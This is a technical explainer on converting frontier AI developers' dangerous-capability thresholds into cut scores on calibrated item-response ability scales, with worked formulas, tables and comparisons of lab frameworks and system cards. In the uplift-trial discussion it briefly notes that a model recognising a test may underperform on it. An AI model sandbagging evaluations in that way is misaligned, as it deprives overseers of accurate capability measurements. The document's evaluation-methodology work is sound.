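# Placing dangerous capability thresholds on a calibrated AI ability scale

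## Capability thresholds, pass rates and the ability scale

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Developers and governments have set such thresholds for biology, cyber operations and autonomous work, meaning long jobs that a model carries out without a person steering it. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold requires a set of threshold tasks, which stand in for the dangerous work, and a required success rate. This rate can be the share of the tasks the model must complete or the chance of success it must have on a single task. Measurement starts from this rate, and deriving it from the threshold's wording is a separate problem.

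A threshold set at a 60% pass rate is meaningful only for a particular set of tasks, because the same model might score 30% on harder tasks and 90% on easier ones. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 87% of the competition problems and 25% of the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder set. Someone who saw only GPT-4's 92% and GPT-5's 87% would wrongly rank GPT-4 above GPT-5.

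Pass rates also stop distinguishing between models near 0% and 100%. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Strong reasoning models would all score near 100% on an old test of common sense. A model that scores 0% on a set of threshold tasks may therefore be just short of the dangerous level or nowhere near it.

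Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring from measuring in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*. The height of a mercury column is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Nobody has that kind of understanding of scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When GPT-4 gets 86% and Claude gets 84%, it is unclear what property the scores depend on, whether other questions on the same subjects would reverse the order, and how much of the two-point gap is noise.

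### The logistic model

Educational testers met the same problem when students sat different exams, and item response theory is the family of statistical models they built to deal with it. The idea is to treat a result as the product of two things, who took the test and what was on it, and to estimate the two separately. For one test-taker and one task, a widely used version gives the chance of success as

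P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability is the position of the test-taker, a model or a person, on the scale. Difficulty is the point on the same scale at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The slope *a*, which psychometricians call discrimination, sets how fast that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference between them.

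Take a task of difficulty 2 and three models whose abilities are 1, 2 and 3:

| Ability | Chance of success if the slope is 1 | Chance of success if the slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 88% |

With a slope of 1, the model at 3 is one unit above the task's difficulty, so its pass rate is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 1/1.37, which is 73%. A slope of 2 doubles the exponent and moves the outer models' pass rates further from 50%. A steep task therefore separates models close to its difficulty very well but hardly separates the others, whose pass rates are all near 0% or 100%.

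The formula assumes that, on a task with slope 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. This assumption lets people treat a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 2 to 3. The formula's predicted success rates also run from 0% to 100%, but random guessing gets 25% on average on four-option questions, so some versions add a guessing parameter.

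A task's slope determines how much passing it counts toward a model's ability estimate. The simplest member of the family, which Georg Rasch set out in 1960, gives every task the same slope. Two models that each pass 12 of the same 20 tasks then get the same estimate, whichever 12 they passed. When slopes differ, passing a steep task raises the estimate more than passing a shallow one. This weighting can reduce the damage from bad answer keys, since *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many low-slope questions in its data had wrong labels.

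When some models have taken both of two tests, we can estimate how a model that took only one would score on the other. Suppose two tests each consist of equally difficult tasks with a slope of 1, and the first test's difficulty is set at 0. Model X passes 73% of the first test, so its ability is 1. It passes 27% of the second, so the second test's difficulty is 2. Model Y takes only the second test and passes half of it, so its ability is 2 and its expected score on the first test is 88%. Real calibration does this for many models and tests at once, by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to the observed scores. Without X, or some other shared test-taker or task, nothing in the data would connect the two tests.

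Calling the formula's output "ability" can be misleading. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability as performance within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence. The protocol matters because the same model will often score higher with better prompts, more attempts or better tools, and the formula will then assign it a higher ability.

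### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty in the example above moves the model from 3 to 103 and the task from 2 to 102. The gap is still 1, so the chance of success is still 73%. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 also leaves the chance at 73%, because the gap becomes 10, the slope becomes 0.1 and their product is still 1. In general, a × (ability − difficulty) stays the same if we add a constant *c* to both positions, or if we multiply both positions by a factor *k* and divide the slope by *k*. Test results therefore cannot favour one version of the scale over another, however many models take part.

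An ability of 3 therefore means nothing until someone chooses the scale's zero and unit, just as a temperature of 3 degrees means nothing until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and estimated everything else relative to it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which applies the method to safety prompts, instead assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, so zero is the average model and one unit is a standard deviation.

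The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general ability scale for models, fitted to scores on dozens of benchmarks. Two models fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water did for Celsius. According to Epoch AI, the fit first runs on a raw scale, where the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. A linear conversion then places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

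In an earlier fit, Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at a raw value of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. Setting these values to 130 and 150 makes one raw unit worth about 23.8 points (20/0.84). This conversion divides every slope by about 23.8 and leaves expected scores unchanged. The March 2023 GPT-4, at 1.60, converts to 125.0. Epoch AI's table lists it at 125.69, from a separate fit that fixes GPT-5 at medium reasoning.

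The two models have no error bars because they sit at 130 and 150 by definition, not because anyone has measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfectly. The interval around any other model describes its position relative to those two, so it includes any uncertainty about them.

Epoch AI warns that a refit can slightly change a model's ECI value even when the model's own scores have not changed, and that it may revisit the scale's two fixed points. One Epoch AI table put OpenAI's o3 at about 144 at both the medium and high settings. A later table put o3 at 147.06, with a 90% interval of 145.34 to 148.51, which excludes the earlier value. Changes in the fitting method and new benchmarks may each account for some of the difference. The intervals cover uncertainty about the current data but not changes from future refits. A threshold written as an ECI value should therefore specify which edition of the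 scale it uses.

GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ability scale. It scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, compared with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 25% on FrontierMath, compared with 1%. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 20 points is a little under a year and a half of progress at the frontier. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

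### Single tasks and whole benchmarks

Standard item response theory models passes and failures on single tasks. ECI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. Each result is a score between 0 and 1, and a benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which the expected score is 50%.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly its expected score rises with ability, so the same score can correspond to different abilities on two equally difficult benchmarks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so a benchmark with a shallower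 slope stays useful over a wider range of ability before it saturates.

Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as reflecting how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, with a wider spread making the slope shallower. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4, all with a slope of 2. A model of ability 2 passes 98% of the easy half and 2% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. At ability 3, the average rises only to 56%, because the model already passed nearly all the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. If every task had difficulty 2, the same increase in ability would raise the score from 50% to 88%.

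A model that scores 50% on a set of tasks may have an even chance on each one, or it may be nearly certain to pass half and fail the rest. The difference matters for thresholds if the dangerous tasks are in the hard half, because the first model would have an even chance on each of them and the second would almost certainly fail. A task-level fit can distinguish the two models, unlike a benchmark-level fit.

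Ho and colleagues chose the coarser level because only the average score is available for many benchmarks. For MMLU, for instance, they use one average over roughly 16,000 questions. This let them combine many more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier question-level work had. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double the weight of that material in the fit without adding any information.

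According to Epoch AI, ECI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's ability. The fit also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence on the ability estimates.

Task-level fitting has the opposite problem, too many tasks and too few test-takers. Human test data often come from thousands of people, while AI evaluations tend to have far more tasks and far fewer models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that a plain fit at this scale is usually unstable, and addresses this by adding prior assumptions that keep slopes and difficulties within plausible bounds. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* similarly reports that with tens or hundreds of distinct models, estimates for single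 questions can be much less precise than those from large human samples. Public leaderboards of open models are an exception. One that Truong and Koyejo use covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions.

### A threshold as an ability value

Once the threshold tasks have difficulties and slopes on a common scale, the required success rate corresponds to a single ability value, the cut score, and the threshold no longer depends on the tasks that first defined it. If the tasks leak into training data, or models saturate them, evaluators can place new tasks on the same scale and keep the cut score. The cut score also applies to models that never took the threshold tasks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* holds task parameters fixed and estimates an unseen model's ability from its answers, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that such estimates, unlike raw pass rates, stay comparable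 when models have answered different questions. Evaluators can also measure how far a model is from the threshold. With a cut score of 160, a model at 153 is seven points short, or about six months at the recent pace of the frontier. All of this requires that the threshold tasks and the general benchmarks share test-takers or tasks, and that both draw on the same ability.

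## How written thresholds become required success rates

A cut score starts from a required success rate, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their capability thresholds by how much a model helps a would-be attacker, what attacks it could carry out alone, or how much it speeds up AI research. Someone then has to choose tasks and numbers to represent these descriptions. Developers mostly do this later, in the system cards (test reports) they publish with new models, and some thresholds still have no published number.

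### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, its fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it to a new model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the framework's two levels as High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wording. The table below condenses that comparison and uses version 3.4 for Anthropic.

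| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber operations | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Upper level: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | None | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |
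| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without a person | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does comparable work against many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Delivers a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
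| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold because it dropped the category in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Version 2.2 had named a dangerous cyber capability but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills, but its policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

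OpenAI's cyber thresholds and Anthropic's condition about replacing its research staff both describe what a model can do by itself. Thresholds of this type are the easiest to convert into required success rates, because evaluators can give the model tasks and count its successes.

The lower biology thresholds of all three companies, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, describe uplift, meaning what people can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. OpenAI's baseline is novices using the tools of 2021, Anthropic's is the tools of 2023, and the baseline for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is no generative AI. Google DeepMind also counts expected harm, which depends on how many attackers can access the model. A model kept in-house could therefore meet OpenAI's High cyber level while adding almost no expected harm.

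For AI research, all three companies have a threshold for the rate of progress, which they compare with an earlier trend.

Anthropic's upper biology threshold shows how much the wording matters. Until May 2026 it covered any model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams with novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, conceded that on a very literal reading many models already did this by making such teams more productive. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.3 of its policy revised the threshold to track the danger better. It now covers a model that lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, put the number of such specialists at perhaps hundreds, and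 set the comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This wording is easier to test because evaluators can measure how specialists score, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The numbers in system cards

Risk managers in aviation and nuclear power use key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for risk, and decide in advance what to do when an indicator reaches a given value. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria covering this and related practices. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The median score on risk analysis and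 evaluation was 17%. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 39%. These scores cover written commitments, so a company might measure more than it promises to.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, likewise notes that OpenAI's framework has almost nothing on evaluations and leaves them to system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is unusually specific. For each biology test it gives a "benchmark of notable capability", a result that Anthropic would treat as a meaningful signal:

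| Test | Benchmark of notable capability | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 or more (lower threshold); a third of experts, and at least three, give a 4 (upper threshold) | Median 2; nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists write a laboratory protocol with the model's help | On average, fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 |
| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help | One plan that graders find both substantially uplifted and credibly executable | None |
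| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least the expert average of 0.221 | 0.574 |
| Predicting and designing biological sequences | Mean above the 75th percentile of human participants; mean above the best participant | Met the percentile benchmark on both parts, did not beat the best participant |

These numbers do not set a single required success rate. The model met the benchmarks for the expert ratings, the long tasks and the image questions, but missed them in both trials with biologists. Anthropic did not combine the results with a formula. It judged that the model had not crossed the upper threshold. It found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower one, but applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway.

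Even a precise criterion can be hard to interpret, because a 90% pass rate on individual checks can mean a much lower chance of a working protocol. In the protocol trial, any one of the 18 critical failures is enough to make the procedure fail. The benchmark of 1.8 failures amounts to a 10% chance of failing each check. If the checks were equally hard and independent, someone exactly at the benchmark would write a flawless protocol 15% of the time (0.9^18). At the observed 4.3 failures, the chance would be under 1%. Real failures probably cluster, because some checks are harder than others and some participants are weaker, so the true figures could be quite different.

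In earlier uplift trials, a model met the criterion if people who used it wrote protocols that scored, on average, twice as high as those of people without it. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82× and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97×, just short of the 2× that Anthropic had set in advance. Graders then found the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so the rise towards 2× and the later dip could both be noise. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on it.

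The gain in ability needed to double a score depends on the starting score. Under the logistic model with a slope of 1, going from 1% to 2% takes 0.70 units of ability, while going from 40% to 80% takes 1.79. If the control group already scores above 50%, doubling its score is impossible. Evaluators therefore need the control group's score to convert a 2× criterion into a required success rate. If the control group scored 25%, the required rate is 50% for a person working with the model. The resulting cut score would apply to the pair, and the ability of the model tested alone could be well above or below it.

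For AI research, Anthropic used a suite of automated tasks with levels expressed in hours of skilled human work, the unit that the evaluation organisation METR uses for its time horizons. On a task that involved speeding up a piece of code, a 300-fold speedup corresponded to 40 hours of work, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. The model reached every 4-hour and 8-hour level that Anthropic had set, and the 40-hour level on two tasks out of three. However, Anthropic relied on its experience of using the model every day, rather than on these results, to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. That experience convinced Anthropic that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

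OpenAI has relied on judgement too. According to Anterola and colleagues, it treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and has not published a test for its Critical biology threshold. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on the phrases "severe scale" and "substantially accelerating", which its framework does not quantify.

### Why biology lacks a defensible number

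Anterola and colleagues tried to derive, for each area, one minimum threshold that all three companies could share, but they did not get a usable one for biology. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success. In cyber operations, breach reports, victim surveys and simulated attacks provide at least some evidence on each of these. Sophisticated biological attacks have effectively not happened in modern times, so all three estimates come from expert judgement and nobody can check them against outcomes.

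A plan succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is also the product of the chances at each stage. The main barrier at some stages is information, which language models supply easily, while at others it is materials, equipment or hands-on skill. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of getting past an informational stage and a 1% chance of getting past a practical one, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made the informational stage certain would double the overall chance and so meet a 2× criterion, but the plan would still fail 99% of the time. Raising the practical stage from 1% to 20% would multiply the overall chance by 20. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose to count only uplift at the practical stages. Their draft rule combines estimates for each stage, which do not yet exist, and triggers when the simulated uplift is large enough, for example 2×.

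The product formula also has problems. If an attacker can try more than one route through a stage, the chance of passing that stage is higher than for any single route. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance together. Laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening some practical barriers, so the low chances of success at those stages may rise.

No existing test can replace these estimates. A replacement would have to be unsaturated, be validated by several companies and cover the whole chain. The virology questions with images are unsaturated, with frontier models scoring around 52% and experts around 22%, but they cover only one stage. Anthropic's uplift trials come close to covering the whole chain, but outsiders cannot replicate them. A 2024 RAND Corporation study had a control group with only internet access and found no significant difference between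 plans made with and without a language model, but it graded whole plans and gave no estimates for separate stages. All three companies' lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, so the obstacle to a common number is the lack of evidence.

### Thresholds on the speed of progress

Anthropic's AI research threshold refers to doubled progress and OpenAI's to fivefold progress, but both amount to one extra year of progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three, as Anterola and colleagues assume. A year at double speed produces two years of progress, and three months at five times the usual speed produce fifteen months of progress. If "several months" meant six, OpenAI's threshold would require two extra years. Anterola and colleagues propose five times the trend for at least three months as a minimum for the whole industry, and they measure it on ECI.

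Anthropic built its own version of ECI, the Anthropic ECI, by combining Epoch AI's public data with its own results. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both datasets, so Anthropic ECI values are not comparable with public ECI values. To measure acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring setting of each of its models and kept only the models that had raised its own record. It then picked one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. The ratio was between 1.86× and 4.3×, depending on which of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview was the breakpoint.

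That range is wide because few models determine each line. Anterola and colleagues read the values off Anthropic's chart as 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, 152 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score rose 16 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.66. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29. Mythos Preview's value also has a large error bar because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely, and Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

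A slope ratio does not depend on the scale's arbitrary zero or unit, because moving the zero changes neither slope and a new unit multiplies both by the same factor. It does depend on a point being worth the same everywhere on the scale. A threshold on the ratio therefore needs no fixed point on the scale, but it also gives no single cut score, because the required score depends on the release date. Mythos Preview came out 134 days after Opus 4.5 and would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the earlier trend. If it had come out a year after Opus 4.5, it would have needed about 227. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could stay under the threshold by waiting, and they suggest external audits of unreleased models.

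Three of the four ratios above exceed 2, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed its threshold, because the threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the speedup. Staff told Anthropic that the advances behind the model came from people, without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. It adds that any speedup up to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models. Its technical staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the model, but Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, partly because experiments also need computing power. When Anthropic checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller or different than they had first seemed.

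These arguments may well be right, but they make the threshold depend on a judgement about causes that outsiders can hardly check. Anthropic uses the measurement mainly to rule danger out, because if progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it. Anterola and colleagues would act on a large speedup whatever its cause, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. Anthropic's threshold has also become harder to reach. In April 2026 Anthropic compared progress with the rate expected without significant AI contributions. By July it also had to measure the doubled rate against the fastest rate it had seen without such contributions over at least three model generations.

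### What a threshold must specify

Evaluators who want to convert a written threshold into a cut score need to know six things, and the minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber operations is one of the few that covers them all:

| What to specify | The proposed cyber minimum |
|---|---|
| Task set | One simulated attack on a corporate network, in 32 steps |
| Required success rate | Anything above zero |
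| How to combine tasks | The model must complete the whole chain |
| Number of attempts | A number fixed in advance |
| Elicitation | A budget of 100 million tokens and one fixed software setup |
| Ruling danger in or out | Ruling in: success triggers extra safeguards |

The choice of how to combine tasks can change which model looks more dangerous. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole chain in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6. A threshold on the average number of steps would not distinguish them. The choice also matters for separate tasks. A model with an independent 60% chance on each of five tasks has an expected score of 60%, an 8% chance of passing all five and a 99% chance of passing at least one.

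A required rate "above zero" doesn't correspond to any point on the ability scale, because the logistic curve never reaches zero. The cut score therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow. Anterola and colleagues want the threshold to trigger when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for success rates, is above zero. A single completion is enough to meet this rule, because a model with a true rate of zero would never succeed. The rule therefore doesn't prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, as they intend. With 10 attempts, a model has an even chance of at least one completion if its true rate is 6.7%. With 50 attempts, 1.4% is enough. Either rate could serve as the required success rate, but they would give different cut scores.

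Ten attempts also give a noisy estimate. GPT-5.5's 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts in an April 2026 evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. Developers also often report the best of several results. Anthropic's biology figures, for example, are mostly the highest scores across several versions of the model, including some without safeguards. If a threshold refers to the best of many tries, a calibration based on average scores will misplace it.

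Elicitation can move a model across several levels at once. On Anthropic's code-speedup task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with the standard software around it, just short of the level for 8 hours of human work. With experimental software it reached 427-fold, well past the level for 40 hours. Token budgets also affect the cyber tests. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, so a model that fails at the smaller budget may only need more tokens.

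A test for ruling danger out uses tasks that a dangerous model could surely do, so failure is reassuring but success proves little. Anthropic's research tasks were of this type, and they stopped being useful once every recent model passed most of them. A test for ruling danger in has to be close enough to the dangerous activity that success is alarming, but failure proves little. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has put less weight on this distinction, which makes it harder to tell how to interpret some of its benchmarks.

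OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the difference between being unable to rule out a dangerous capability and concluding that a model has it. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On August 18, it described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on September 1 it classified the model as Critical. On an ability scale, a developer can no longer rule danger out once the upper end of a model's error interval passes the cut score, and can rule danger in only when the whole interval lies above it. A threshold also needs a rule for models whose interval contains the cut score, because they meet neither standard.

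## Computing the ability value from a required success rate

Evaluators first have to compute the cut score, however the threshold treats models whose error interval contains it. For a single task, the logistic formula gives the chance of success at a given ability. Evaluators set that chance to *p*, the success rate the threshold requires, and solve for the ability.

1. Put the cut score in the place of ability: p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (cut score − difficulty))).
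2. Divide the chance of success by the chance of failure, which leaves only the exponential: p / (1 − p) = exp(a × (cut score − difficulty)).
3. Take the natural logarithm, divide by the slope and add the difficulty:

cut score = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

The odds of success are p / (1 − p). At a required rate of 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the cut score equals the task's difficulty regardless of the slope. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386. Dividing the logarithm by the slope converts it to points on the ability scale, so a shallower slope puts the cut score further from the difficulty.

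WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. For a required success rate of 80%, the formula adds 1.386/0.08 = 17.3 points on WeirdML and 1.386/0.21 = 6.6 points on ARC-AGI.

| Required score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Cut score on WeirdML | Cut score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.386 | 128.1 | 138.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 145.4 | 145.4 |
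| 65% | 0.619 | 153.1 | 148.3 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 162.7 | 152.0 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 172.9 | 155.9 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 182.2 | 159.4 |

At a required success rate of 80%, the cut scores differ by 10.7 points, or about nine months at the frontier's recent pace. Cut scores also change faster as the required rate approaches 0% or 100%. Raising the requirement on WeirdML from 90% to 95% adds 9.3 points, more than raising it from 50% to 65%. Any error in the slope also shifts the cut score for every requirement other than 50%. Epoch AI's table gives slopes to two decimals, so WeirdML's 0.08 could be anything from 0.075 to 0.085, and this rounding alone puts the 80% cut score between 161.7 and 163.9.

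The formula changes slightly when a fit defines difficulty differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, uses the exponent slope × ability − difficulty, so the slope doesn't multiply the difficulty. The cut score is then (difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p))) / slope. Putting parameters from one version into the formula for the other would give a meaningless number. The paper also allows a model to have several abilities, each with its own slope. With two abilities, a required success rate fixes only their weighted sum. Many pairs of abilities give the same sum, so there is no single cut score.

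### Sets of tasks

Most thresholds involve several tasks of different difficulty. Evaluators can compute the expected success rate on each task at a given ability and average these rates. Doing this at every ability produces what psychometricians call the test characteristic curve. The cut score for a required average success rate is the ability at which the curve reaches that rate.

Take an invented set of five threshold tasks with difficulties of 140, 146, 150, 156 and 165, all with a slope of 0.15, and a required average of 60%. No simple formula gives the ability directly, so evaluators have to search for it:

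| Ability | Task at 140 | Task at 146 | Task at 150 | Task at 156 | Task at 165 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 82% | 65% | 50% | 29% | 10% | 47.0% |
| 155 | 90% | 79% | 68% | 46% | 18% | 60.5% |
| 160 | 95% | 89% | 82% | 65% | 32% | 72.6% |

At 155 the average is about 0.5 percentage points too high. The curve there rises by about 2.6 percentage points for each point of ability, so evaluators need to lower the ability value by about 0.5/2.6 = 0.2 points, to 154.8. Putting 154.8 back into the formula gives expected rates of 90%, 79%, 67%, 46% and 18%, which average 60%.

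Treating the set as one task with the average difficulty, 151.4, underestimates the ability needed for an 80% success rate. This shortcut gives 160.6, while the actual curve gives 163.6. For a 60% requirement, the shortcut gives 154.1, which is close. The shortcut is too low because it uses a slope of 0.15, while the spread in difficulty flattens the average curve to a slope of about 0.11 near its midpoint.

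The required success rate can also apply to each task separately or to a whole run through the set. If the model needs at least a 50% chance on each task, the hardest task sets the cut score at 165, where the average success rate across the five tasks is 82%. If it needs a 50% chance of solving all five tasks in one run, the five chances must multiply to 0.5, assuming that the outcomes are independent. This puts the cut score at about 168.7, where the chances are 98.7%, 96.8%, 94.3%, 87.0% and 63.5%, and their product is 49.8%.

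| Requirement for the five tasks | Cut score |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of solving at least one | 134.8 |
| Average success of 50% | 151.1 |
| Average success of 60% | 154.8 |
| Average success of 80% | 163.6 |
| At least 50% on every task | 165.0 |
| 50% chance of solving all five in one run | 168.7 |

For the same tasks and calibration, the ability values for these requirements span 34 points, which is well over two years of progress at the frontier. A policy that specifies only that a model "can do" the threshold tasks is compatible with all of these requirements.

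A cut score also differs from a pass mark, because counting successes in one run often puts models on the wrong side of it. A model exactly at the cut score of 154.8 solves three tasks on average, but it solves two or fewer in more than a quarter of runs. A model at 150, almost five points below the cut score, solves three or more in about 44% of runs.

The standard error of an ability estimated from one run through the tasks is 1 / (a × √S), where S is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the tasks. At an ability of 154.8, S is 0.87 and the standard error is about 7 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 14 points either way. Ten runs would reduce the standard error to 2.3 points if the curves described this model exactly, but they do not, because a model may be unusually good or bad at a particular task for its ability. Averaging out these differences requires more tasks, not just more runs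 of the same five. The calculation also treats the task difficulties as exact, although evaluators have to estimate them.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a benchmark's overall scores scatter most around an expected score of 50% and less near the ends, with a standard deviation proportional to √(p × (1 − p)). At high scores, the curve relating expected score to ability flattens faster than the scatter shrinks, so ability estimates become less certain. Suppose the scatter on WeirdML was 5 percentage points at an expected score of 50%. The error in ability would then be 2.5 points at 50%, 3.1 points at 80% and 5.7 points at 95%. An evaluator who requires a 95% success rate must therefore judge models where the benchmark measures ability poorly.

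### Guessing floors and score ceilings

The guessing parameter in some versions of the logistic model is a floor, *c*, which is 25% for four-option questions:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) carried this model over from exams to AI, with each problem or video game as a test question and each AI system as an examinee. Solving it for ability gives

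cut score = difficulty + ln((p − c) / (1 − p)) / a

With a floor of 25% and a slope of 0.15, a required rate of 80% puts the cut score 6.7 points above the difficulty, compared with 9.2 points without a floor. A required rate of 50% puts it 4.6 points below the difficulty. With the floor, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, halfway between the floor and 100%, instead of 50%. Required rates of 25% or less have no cut score, since every model meets them by guessing.

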